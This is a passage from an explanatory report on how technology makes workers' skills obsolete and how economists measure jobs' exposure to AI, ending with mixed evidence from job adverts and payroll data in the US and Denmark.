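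A simpler explanation, that employers froze the pay of people they had hired on inflated salaries, could account for the loss of the 5% premium but not for these workers falling 6% behind, because a freeze should have ended once their pay matched that of other industries. A more serious weakness is that the records omit anyone who moved abroad or left the private sector. If the most successful French engineers went to California, the average for those who stayed would look worse. However, pay growth fell across the whole distribution, including near the bottom, so the emigration of a few top engineers is unlikely to be the main reason.

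The result has survived several revisions. The latest version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), calls the losses "sizeable" and still attributes them to faster skill obsolescence. Hombert's website still gives the long-run gap as 6%. The new version adds that during the boom, money flowed disproportionately to the firms whose workers would later suffer the largest falls in productivity. If so, some of the high starting salaries reflected investors' enthusiasm, which poorly predicts how long a skill will last.

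### The end of Flash

In 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple would no longer support Adobe Flash, then a popular set of tools for making animations and applications for the web. Demand for Flash developers collapsed, but *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) found no fall in their hourly wages. The data came from an online marketplace for freelancers, which the Upjohn Institute's *The Effect of Demand Shocks on Human Capital Acquisition Strategies* (2016) identifies as Upwork, formerly oDesk.

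Wages held up because developers left Flash as quickly as demand for it fell. Suppose there are 100 Flash jobs and 100 developers who want them. If 70 of the jobs disappear and 70 of the developers switch to something else, each remaining job still has one applicant, and clients gain no power to push down pay. Younger and less specialised developers left fastest, as did those with other good skills. Newcomers also avoided Flash.

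The 2025 version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* explains that people left even though the pay had not changed because part of the reward for a job is what the worker learns from it, much as Rosen argued. Say an hour of Flash work paid $25, and the experience was worth another $5 in future earnings. The announcement eliminated only the $5. A 25-year-old had good reason to leave, but someone close to retirement had lost very little. This is why a dying technology tends to end up with fewer and older workers, whose wages may even rise.

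It also means an employer who keeps using an old technology can't count on cheap labour. Horton and Tambe found that workers avoided projects with declining skills unless the pay was substantially higher, though older workers minded less. In Chari and Hopenhayn's model, employers also have to pay assistants extra to learn an old technology.

The Flash case is good evidence that a skill can become obsolete without its hourly wage falling, but much weaker evidence that the people who had the skill lost nothing. The hourly wage for Flash work excludes developers who left, some of whom may have spent months learning another language or accepted lower rates for their next kind of work. The French study keeps following people who move to other industries within the French private sector, and those who lost were also young and technically trained. A study that looked only at wages for 1990s web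 programming in France might have found no loss there either.

Freelancers on such a website are also unusually free to switch work. They can bid for a different kind of project the next day, without waiting for an employer to retrain or dismiss them. The announcement also gave them a clear warning, which most workers never get.

### When the job disappears too

Workers who lose a long-held job can earn much less for years afterward. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania records to follow people who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff in the 1980s. Their earnings began to fall about three years before they left, as their firms got into trouble. More than five years after leaving, they still earned about 25% less than comparable workers who had kept their jobs.

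Later research has found similar lasting losses. *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2021) cites a study which found that displaced workers still earned 20% less after 15 to 20 years. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury found that the earnings of people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010 roughly halved in the first few months. Unemployment can explain that initial drop, but economists have long argued over why pay stays low for decades.

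Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, suggest that much of the loss workers suffer when they lose a job comes from skill obsolescence that the old job had hidden. A worker who learned the trade years ago can keep using her employer's existing technology, but new jobs in the same occupation use newer technology and require new skills. The difference may not affect her while she keeps her job. Once she loses it, she has to meet the new requirements or find other work.

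The basic model has only two occupations, one of which pays more and demands more skill. Suppose bookkeepers earn $60,000 and workers in the other occupation earn $40,000. With the introduction of a new system, new bookkeeping jobs require more skill and pay $66,000. Ten bookkeepers then lose their jobs when a firm closes. Seven can use the new system and gain $6,000 each, while the other three have to move to the lower-paid occupation and lose $20,000 each. The group loses $1,800 per worker on average, even though bookkeeping now pays more.

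The general condition is simple. If the new technology raises pay in the occupation by a fraction γ, and the alternative pays a fraction η less than the old job did, displaced workers lose on average when the share who have to switch is greater than:

γ / (η + γ)

Here γ is 0.1 and η is 0.33, so the threshold is 23%. The smaller the rise in pay and the worse the alternative, the fewer people have to switch before the average displaced worker is worse off.

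To test this, Braxton and Taska measured how the share of job adverts asking for computer or software skills changed in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They combined this with a US survey of people who had lost jobs through no fault of their own. The workers who lost the most came from the occupations where these requirements had grown fastest, according to their summary for the Stone Centre, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*. The extra losses were among people who changed occupation, as the model predicts.

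In their *Online Appendix* (2022), Braxton and Taska show that occupations with fast-growing software requirements kept about the same share of employment on average, and that their pay grew faster than pay in other occupations. Architecture had the largest increase in software requirements, while transport and food service had some of the smallest.

### What the 45% means

Braxton and Taska conclude that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Economists can estimate such a share by fitting a line that relates the average loss in each occupation to the growth in its software requirements. They extend the line back to zero growth to estimate the loss without technological change, and attribute the rest to technology. For example, if displaced workers lose 10% of their earnings on average, and the line implies a loss of 5.5% with no technological change,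 then technology accounts for 4.5 of the 10 percentage points, or 45%.

The calculation is reliable only if workers in fast-changing and slow-changing occupations would otherwise have had similar losses. This may not be true, because fast-changing occupations employ more graduates and older workers and involve more mental work, and such workers may have more to lose from a layoff even without changes in software. Sarah Bana also points out that conditions in a worker's occupation can differ greatly from those in the economy as a whole, so two people who lose their jobs in the same month may have very different chances of finding another.

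The measure of technology is also crude. It counts adverts that mention any computer skill, so it can detect when software arrives in an occupation but not when one program replaces another. Adverts for programmers listed computer skills in both 2007 and 2017, so the measure would barely register a Flash developer's problem.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury attribute more than half of the wage loss to the end of a particularly good match between a worker and an employer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 45%. A bookkeeper may have been a good match because she knew an old system that few other firms still used, so the same lost wages would be included in both shares. Because the shares can overlap, they can't be added together, and the 45% is best read as evidence that technology accounts for a large part of the loss.

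### How far is the next occupation?

In Braxton and Taska's model, everyone who can't meet the new requirements moves to the same alternative job. In reality, a displaced bookkeeper could become a payroll clerk, a receptionist or a warehouse worker, and her old skills would be worth very different amounts in each.

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How General Is Human Capital?*, measured this with German surveys of what people do at work. They describe each occupation by the mix of tasks it involves and calculate the distance between two occupations as:

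distance = 1 − (sum of a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Here a and b are a task's importance in the first and second occupations, and each sum runs over all the tasks. The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The table applies the formula to some invented jobs.

| Occupation | Keeping records | Dealing with people | Handling goods | Distance from bookkeeper |
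| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeper | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Payroll clerk | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Receptionist | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Warehouse worker | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.83 |

Distance matters because much of what people learn at work is useful only for particular tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg estimate that such task-specific skills account for up to 52% of wage growth. Suppose the bookkeeper earns $10 an hour more than when she started, and $5 of that comes from her skill at bookkeeping tasks. She would keep nearly all of the $5 if she became a payroll clerk but lose most of it if she moved to the warehouse.

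Workers' choices are consistent with this. German workers who changed occupation tended to move to similar ones, and the more experience they had, the more similar the new occupation was. A 50-year-old who leaves bookkeeping for a warehouse job gives up skill built over decades, far more than a 22-year-old would. This may also help explain why Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found such large losses, since they studied only long-serving workers.

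The formula gives the same distance in both directions, although an accountant can become a bookkeeper much more easily than a bookkeeper can become an accountant. It also treats everyone in an occupation alike, so it overstates the distance to a receptionist's job for a bookkeeper who excels at dealing with clients. Nor does it account for whether the next occupation faces the same technology, and Fan found that it often does.

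### Cheap and costly moves

Most people in a shrinking occupation lose far less than 25% of their earnings. Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, followed more than 2.4 million American workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who started in an occupation that later shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5% less in total than other workers, a gap close to earlier estimates for Sweden and Norway. They worked in slightly more quarters, so the gap came from lower pay while employed.

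The losses are probably smaller than in Pennsylvania because occupations usually shrink slowly. Some people retire, others leave for better jobs, and many keep their old job for years while employers hire fewer newcomers. A mass layoff removes these options and forces people to look for work at a time they did not choose, often alongside former colleagues with the same skills. Having time to move clearly helps workers a lot, although the two groups also differ in other ways, since Barth and colleagues did not study only long-serving workers.

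Being young and being educated also seem to help. A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that, among workers who had lost jobs because of technology, the young, the college-educated and those in cities lost about half as much as the others over the following decade, because they changed occupation more readily. But Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology hurt young workers and graduates as much as anyone. The findings may differ because Goldman Sachs looked only at people who had lost their jobs, when the ability to change occupation matters most, while Kogan and colleagues also included the many people who stayed in their jobs.

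Youth and a good degree did not protect the French engineers either. They kept their jobs and got smaller raises, so nothing forced them to reconsider, and many may not have noticed how far they had fallen behind. The Flash developers had a public announcement to warn them and a website full of other projects to turn to. Even before their wages fell, they could also see that the experience they were gaining had lost its value.

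A long-serving employee usually gets no such signal. Her pay reflects her value to an employer that still uses the old system, and according to the vintage models, the better she is with that system, the further her pay can fall when she leaves. A bookkeeper like this can learn more about the value of her skills from adverts for new bookkeeping jobs than from her payslip, and she is much better off reading them while she still has a job.

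## How do economists estimate which work AI can do?

Job adverts and payslips show a change in demand for a skill only after it has begun. For earlier warning, economists compare the tasks in each occupation with what AI can do, and combine the results into an exposure score. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

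### Scoring a bookkeeper

Eloundou and colleagues started with 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET. For each one, raters judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs, without lowering quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone would do this, and indirectly exposed if it would also take software built on top of the model. All other tasks are unexposed. An occupation's score is then:

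exposure = sum, over all tasks, of weight × (1 if directly exposed, δ if indirectly exposed, 0 if unexposed)

The weights add up to 1, and tasks labeled "core" in O*NET get twice the weight of supplementary ones. δ is the credit for a speed-up that needs extra software, usually ½. The table shows the calculation for a bookkeeper with only six tasks and invented ratings.

| Task | Weight | Exposure | Score | Weight × score |
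| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match order forms with invoices | 20% | Indirect | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Reconcile bank records | 20% | Indirect | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Prepare payroll | 20% | Indirect | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Write to customers about unpaid bills | 20% | Direct | 1 | 0.20 |
| Explain expense rules to colleagues | 10% | Direct | 1 | 0.10 |
| Take cash to the bank | 10% | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | | | | **0.60** |

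The same bookkeeper would score 0.30 if δ were 0 and 0.90 if it were 1. The national figures also vary widely with δ. By the human raters' labels, the share of American workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% when only direct exposure counts (δ = 0), about 19% when δ is ½, and 49% when indirect exposure counts in full (δ = 1).

An occupation can score 0.50 because a chatbot alone could speed up half of its tasks, or because a chatbot could speed up all of them but only with extra software. The bookkeeper's score of 0.60 is therefore not a share of tasks. It also doesn't mean that AI will take over 60% of the job, or that the bookkeeper has a 60% chance of losing it.

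People, mostly annotators with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models, and GPT-4 each labelled the tasks. They agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81% of the time. This is only slightly more than chance, because both gave this label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. They agreed more on overall exposure, especially after averaging across an occupation's tasks.

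### From whole occupations to tasks

Earlier researchers rated whole occupations. For *The Future of Employment*, which first circulated in 2013, Frey and Osborne had machine-learning experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model based on nine O*NET characteristics, such as originality and finger dexterity, to extend the labels to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, and that bookkeeping clerks had a 98% probability of being automatable.

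In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title do different work. Only 24% of the workers in that bookkeeping group could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. When they used a survey of what individual workers do, the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%. Most of the gap between this figure and the earlier estimate of 47% therefore comes from treating everyone with the same job title as identical, not from a difference in what machines can do.

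Later scores focused on AI. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated how suitable work activities are for machine learning. Webb (2020) compared the wording of AI patents with that of job tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked advances in AI, such as image recognition, to the abilities each occupation requires. Eloundou and colleagues were the first of this group to focus on language models and to use one as a rater.

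### What people use AI for

All of these scores are judgements about what AI could do. AI companies can also examine what people ask their products to do. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, combined the 2023 ratings with records of conversations with Claude. A task counts towards their "observed exposure" only if the 2023 raters thought AI could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The task gets full weight if Claude does all of it and half weight if Claude only helps. They also weight tasks by the time workers spend on them.

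Computer programmers rank highest, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives and data entry keyers. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero. Use lags far behind the ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, raters in 2023 judged 94% of tasks to be within reach of AI, but Claude covered only 33%. Some of the gap is probably due to law and habit. For example, the raters judged that a chatbot could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

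In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with the chatbot Copilot from 2024 and recorded both what the user wanted and what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activity in common. An occupation scores higher if people often use Copilot for its activities, if Copilot usually completes them, and if it can handle at least a moderate part of the work. Sales, computing and office jobs rank near the top.

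Chat logs cover only people who use the product, so economists also survey workers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They showed each worker the ten most important activities in their occupation, then asked which ones they performed and which of those they regularly used AI for.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers did so. The highest rate for any single activity was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody surveyed reported using AI to drive a truck or to take samples from patients.

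Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends much more on the worker than on the task. The task explains about 11% of the variation, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Practice may be one reason some people use AI for much more of their work than colleagues who do the same things. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than recent adopters, though keen users may also have started earlier. An exposure score can't capture these differences between workers in the same occupation.

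### How far do the measures agree?

The measures broadly agree that AI is more useful at a desk than on a building site. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between their score and the 2023 ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bick and colleagues compared older scores with the share of workers in each occupation who use AI:

| Score | Correlation with actual use |
| --- | --- |
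| Felten, Raj and Seamans (human abilities) | 0.73 |
| 2023 ratings, δ = 1 | 0.70 |
| 2023 ratings, δ = ½ | 0.63 |
| Webb (patents) | 0.48 |
| 2023 ratings, δ = 0 | 0.21 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (machine learning) | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, the best predictor, Felten's score, predates ChatGPT. Rai, in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, suggests this is because Felten's score and the 2023 ratings both largely measure how much of a job is mental work. The two are indeed highly correlated (0.83), according to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026). If Rai is right, anything else that affects office workers, such as a hiring slump after a boom, can look like an effect of AI.

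Individual occupations can differ greatly from the general pattern. Based on the 2023 ratings, Bick and colleagues would have expected 61% of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 17% did. For receptionists, the figures were 54% and 8%. Privacy rules and fixed procedures may explain much of these gaps. Laundry workers used AI more than expected, at 49% rather than 21%. Some occupations in the comparison have as few as 20 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A few of the strangest results are therefore probably due to chance.

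Data entry keyers are a more worrying case. They rank third on Anthropic's list, with 67% of their work covered, yet only 27% of the keyers in the survey used AI. Both figures could be right, because a firm can send documents straight to Claude through its own software without any typist using AI. The logs would then show heavy use, while the survey would count the typist as a non-user, or leave her out if she had lost her job. A low rate of use in a survey is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe.

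Results also differ depending on which platform's chat logs are used. Bick and colleagues compared how use of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot is distributed across 332 work activities, and the correlation between any two platforms was at most 0.4. Correlations were higher, between 0.62 and 0.69, when the activities were ranked by use. Much of the problem is that the software classifying conversations usually doesn't know the user's job. A lawyer polishing a contract, for example, is probably counted under "Edit written materials or documents". That activity accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations, but O*NET lists it only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers.

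People also use AI for tasks outside their own occupation, which accounted for almost 17% of work-related messages in an OpenAI analysis reported by TechInformed. A shop owner who does her own accounts with ChatGPT would make bookkeepers appear more exposed to AI, even if no bookkeeper used it. Attributing her use to bookkeepers would be a mistake, but it would still be informative about demand for their work, since she may have stopped paying one.

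A platform's customers also differ from the workforce as a whole. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of American jobs, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Yin and Ogut calculated that if a government used a ranking based on these conversations to distribute a $10 billion retraining fund, about 39% of the money would go to occupations that don't count as exposed once the ranking reflects the actual workforce.

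### Ratings that age

The 2023 ratings describe a chatbot that handles text. AI agents now use browsers and office programs and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of the extra software the raters had to imagine now exists.

Newer models give widely different scores when they repeat the exercise. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compared three of them. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, their average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and they agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels. Progress in AI can't explain the spread, because all three models belong to roughly the same generation and judged the same tasks by the same rules.

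Rankings of occupations seem to vary less between raters than the scores themselves. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on which AI model did the rating, so it relies only on the order of occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses different rules, based on whether AI could learn a task by trial and error, and its three raters produced almost the same ranking. The raters could still all be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share the same misconceptions.

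Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rewrote the rules for rating tasks to cover an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. Seven models read recent news and research about each task, split the task into steps, and rated it by the step that takes up most of the time. The table shows how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for speed-ups that need extra software (δ) | 2023 ratings | New ratings |
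| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new raters found more tasks that AI can speed up by itself, but gave much less credit for software that nobody has built yet. Whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on δ, which researchers choose rather than measure. In a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to fit Claude use, the exposure score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The seven models were fairly small and were rating systems more capable than themselves, so their ratings may have been too cautious.

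### Why exposure is not obsolescence

A task's exposure rating does not show whether AI will raise or lower the value of the skill involved. Suppose a bookkeeper writes ten financial reports a week, at four hours each, and AI halves the time. If her clients still want ten reports, she has 20 hours of work left, and her skill at writing them loses value. If lower prices lead them to order 25, she has 50 hours of work, and her skill may gain value. The task has the same exposure rating in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between technology that assists workers and technology that replaces them.

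Usage records can't settle how AI will affect jobs and pay either. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a company whose programmers become 50% more productive might hire fewer of them or take on more ambitious projects. Anthropic gives extra weight to tasks that Claude does by itself, which helps to identify what AI is replacing, but it counts easy and expert tasks alike. In Autor and Thompson's model, losing easy tasks tends to have the opposite effect on pay from losing expert ones.

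The effect on workers also depends on whether exposure is spread across a job or confined to a few tasks. Hampole and colleagues argue that high average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentration in certain tasks can offset this. If AI takes over only a bookkeeper's invoice matching, she can spend the time on clients, but if it makes every task a little faster, she has no obvious use for the hours she saves.

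More seriously, task lists leave out the links between tasks. By matching invoices by hand, for example, a bookkeeper may learn which supplier overcharges, which she needs to know when a dispute arises. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that workers do some tasks to prepare for others, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs can't be broken down into tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raters in Yin, Vu and Persico's comparison disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Such jobs depend heavily on coordination and judgement, so the scores are least reliable for the work that task lists describe worst.

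Radiology is the best-known example of wrongly inferring that AI will replace a job because it can do one of the job's tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. The shortage shows that an occupation can thrive even when one of its tasks is highly exposed to AI. It doesn't show that AI raised demand for radiologists, because an ageing population also needs more scans.

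### Did earlier scores predict anything?

Early estimates have a discouraging record. Frey and Osborne gave the job of bookkeeping clerk a 98% probability of being automatable, but more than a decade later about 1.6 million Americans still did it. This doesn't quite refute them, since they estimated what would become technically possible over perhaps a decade or two, not how many jobs would disappear. Anthropic cites a similar attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

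Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues tested older scores against unemployment and found that none predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well by itself. The scores were also only weakly correlated with one another, sometimes negatively. A weighted combination of five scores explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. That is an improvement, but a combination chosen because it fits known outcomes will usually do worse at predicting future ones.

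The 2023 ratings predict where people use AI reasonably well, as the correlations of 0.63 and 0.70 suggest, but mostly by separating office work from other work. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that the 2023 ratings class as exposed. Given two such tasks, only one of which people use Claude for, someone relying on the 2023 ratings would identify that one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With the new ratings, they would be right about 64% of the time.

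Anthropic compared its score with the US government's job forecasts for 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, forecast growth was 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 ratings alone had no such relationship. But this compares one prediction with another, and Yin and Ogut found that 45% of the association disappears when the score reflects the occupations of the whole workforce rather than those of Claude's users.

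The most important test of an exposure score is whether it predicts actual changes in employment, but this is hard to test. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) identifies one difficulty in its title. If exposed jobs were already declining, a score can appear to predict losses that AI did not cause. The choice of rater can also change the result. When Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment across American counties, they found a statistically significant fall using one model's ratings and a small rise that could have been chance using another's.

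## Has AI already changed which skills are in demand?

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists can study what employers have done with AI as well as what it could do. Suppose an accounting firm with ten bookkeepers starts using AI. The firm might cut two of the jobs, replace two of the bookkeepers with client advisers, or keep all ten but have them check entries made by AI instead of making their own. A headcount would show only the first change, and a count of staff by job title would show the first two but miss the bookkeepers' new tasks. Economists therefore need different data to study job losses, changes in the mix of jobs, and changes in the skills used within a job.

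### Are there fewer adverts for exposed jobs?

Economists in three parts of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have looked for an effect of AI in job adverts collected by Lightcast, but only those at the Dallas Fed found a clear one. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith, compares Texas adverts for occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same industry. It uses Anthropic's exposure score, which draws on what people use Claude for. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, adverts had fallen by 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025, compared with the period before ChatGPT. Estimates for the whole United States were similar.

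They also followed Texas firms that advertised throughout the period. Firms whose earlier adverts were for more exposed jobs cut their advertising by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. New firms that need fewer people therefore can't explain most of the decline.

These are differences between more and less exposed jobs, and most jobs aren't very exposed by this measure. Medical records technicians, for example, have a score of nearly 5%, which implies about 4% fewer adverts than for an occupation with no exposure. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced the total number of adverts in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

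The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) uses the same exposure score and source of job adverts but reaches a different conclusion. Adverts for exposed occupations declined relative to those for other occupations, but the gap began to open before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. If AI had caused the gap, the gap should have appeared after ChatGPT's release and probably widened as more firms adopted AI.

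Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, counted each firm's or industry's job adverts across all occupations. Firms and industries that used more AI did not later post fewer adverts. The few clear results pointed to a slight increase, which Liu and Webber think reflects the type of firm that invests in AI. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, it would have added only about 0.1% to the number of adverts in 2025.

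| | Dodini and Smith | New York Fed | Liu and Webber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Occupations within an industry; firms with different mixes of jobs | Occupations across the economy | Whole firms and whole industries |
| Measure of AI | Use of Claude for the occupation's tasks | Use of Claude for the occupation's tasks | AI use that businesses report; adverts asking for AI skills |
| Data end | Early 2026 | 2025 | November 2025 |
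| Result | 8–9% fewer adverts at more exposed firms | A gap that predates ChatGPT | No fall in total adverts |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counts. Suppose a hospital usually advertises 100 jobs for clerks and 100 for nurses, and one year it advertises 96 and 104. Adverts for clerks have fallen by about 8% relative to those for nurses, but the total is still 200. Dodini and Smith would detect the shift between occupations, while Liu and Webber would see no change. Liu and Webber themselves say that any large fall in some occupations must so far have been offset by hiring for other work.

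The same example casts doubt on the 2.6% figure. A comparison between occupations measures only the difference between them, so estimating a total requires an assumption about jobs with no exposure. If firms moved some of their hiring into those jobs, the total fell by less than the comparison suggests.

Liu and Webber's data also start only in September 2023, when the government survey they use became complete. Dodini and Smith report that much of the relative decline had already happened by the end of that year, so Liu and Webber's starting point would already include most of it.

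The wider hiring slowdown is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's finding that exposed occupations cluster in information, finance and professional services. These industries are sensitive to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise sharply several months before ChatGPT appeared. Dodini and Smith's comparison within industries controls for a slump that hits all of finance or all of technology, but not for one that hits programmers in every industry, as could happen if firms postponed software projects when borrowing became expensive.

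Neither the choice of unit nor interest rates fully explains why the gap stopped growing in New York's data and kept growing in Dallas's. One possibility is that the boom in AI investment led technology firms to advertise more jobs of every kind, which would hide a decline in comparisons across the whole economy but not within industries. For now, there is good evidence that employers advertise relatively fewer exposed jobs than they did, but much weaker evidence of how much of the decline AI has caused.

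### Young workers in America

Job adverts measure the jobs employers want to fill, not how many people are employed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. Wang and colleagues report that the study found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

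The 16% decline is relative to employment of young people in less exposed occupations. If employment in those occupations had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 8%. The estimate also allows for changes that affect a whole firm, so it does not simply reflect trouble at firms that employ many young programmers.

Liu and Webber report that more experienced workers in the same occupations had stable or growing employment, and that the losses occurred where people mainly use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' work, which makes it some of the strongest evidence that AI has already reduced demand for certain workers.

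Iscenko and Millet object that an ordinary hiring slowdown can look much the same. A firm might have 40 bookkeepers aged 22 to 25. Each year ten of them turn 26, and the firm hires ten new ones. If it hires only five, the young group shrinks by 12.5% within a year, though nobody has lost a job. The older group doesn't shrink, because the ten who turned 26 have joined it. Hiring slowed most in exposed occupations, so some of the 16% could come from this effect. AI could still be partly responsible, because it may be one reason hiring slowed.

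If AI has reduced firms' need for beginners, they should advertise fewer junior posts but as many senior ones. Iscenko and Millet found that adverts for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI had declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and the New York Fed found no clear divergence either. But this test uses only a small share of adverts, because Lightcast classifies a job as junior or senior only if the wording is clear. In Wang and colleagues' sample, just 7% of adverts were classified as junior and 6% as senior. The rest probably include many entry-level jobs.

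Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey. That survey covers far fewer people, so it could easily miss a decline among the young. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms and found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at those that adopted AI. CIO Dive cites a Stanford report in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024. That figure has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the software industry.

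### Two answers from Denmark

Danish researchers can link surveys about AI to government records of everyone's pay, which American researchers can't easily do. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about their use of chatbots, then used difference-in-differences to compare the later earnings and hours of users and non-users. Wang and colleagues summarise the 2026 version of the study as finding precisely estimated zero effects on both earnings and hours. But workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment in Denmark.

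A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found a substantial effect on firms' employment. Bonin and colleagues identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed their payrolls month by month. Adopters tend to be larger than other firms and to employ more people in exposed occupations, so the researchers compared each firm's employment with a projection of its own earlier trend. Adopters fell further behind their trends than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. If a firm of 50 people had been on course to reach 60, a shortfall of 11% would leave it with about 53.

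The shortfall came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. It was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others, and wages did not change.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Humlum and Vestergaard measure what happens to people who have jobs and use chatbots. A bookkeeper can keep the same hours and salary while her employer decides not to hire a second bookkeeper, and the person who would have got that job doesn't appear among the chatbot users. The two teams also measure different things, since an employee who asks ChatGPT to improve an email is using a chatbot even if the firm has changed nothing.

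Still, the 11% may overstate the effect of AI. Firms often adopt new technology while they are growing fast, and fast growth rarely lasts, so some adopters would have fallen behind their earlier trends even without AI. The 7% shortfall in less exposed occupations hints at this, though a firm with fewer office workers may also need fewer people to support them. The firms that fell behind employ too few people to affect the national total. Highly exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption.

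### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

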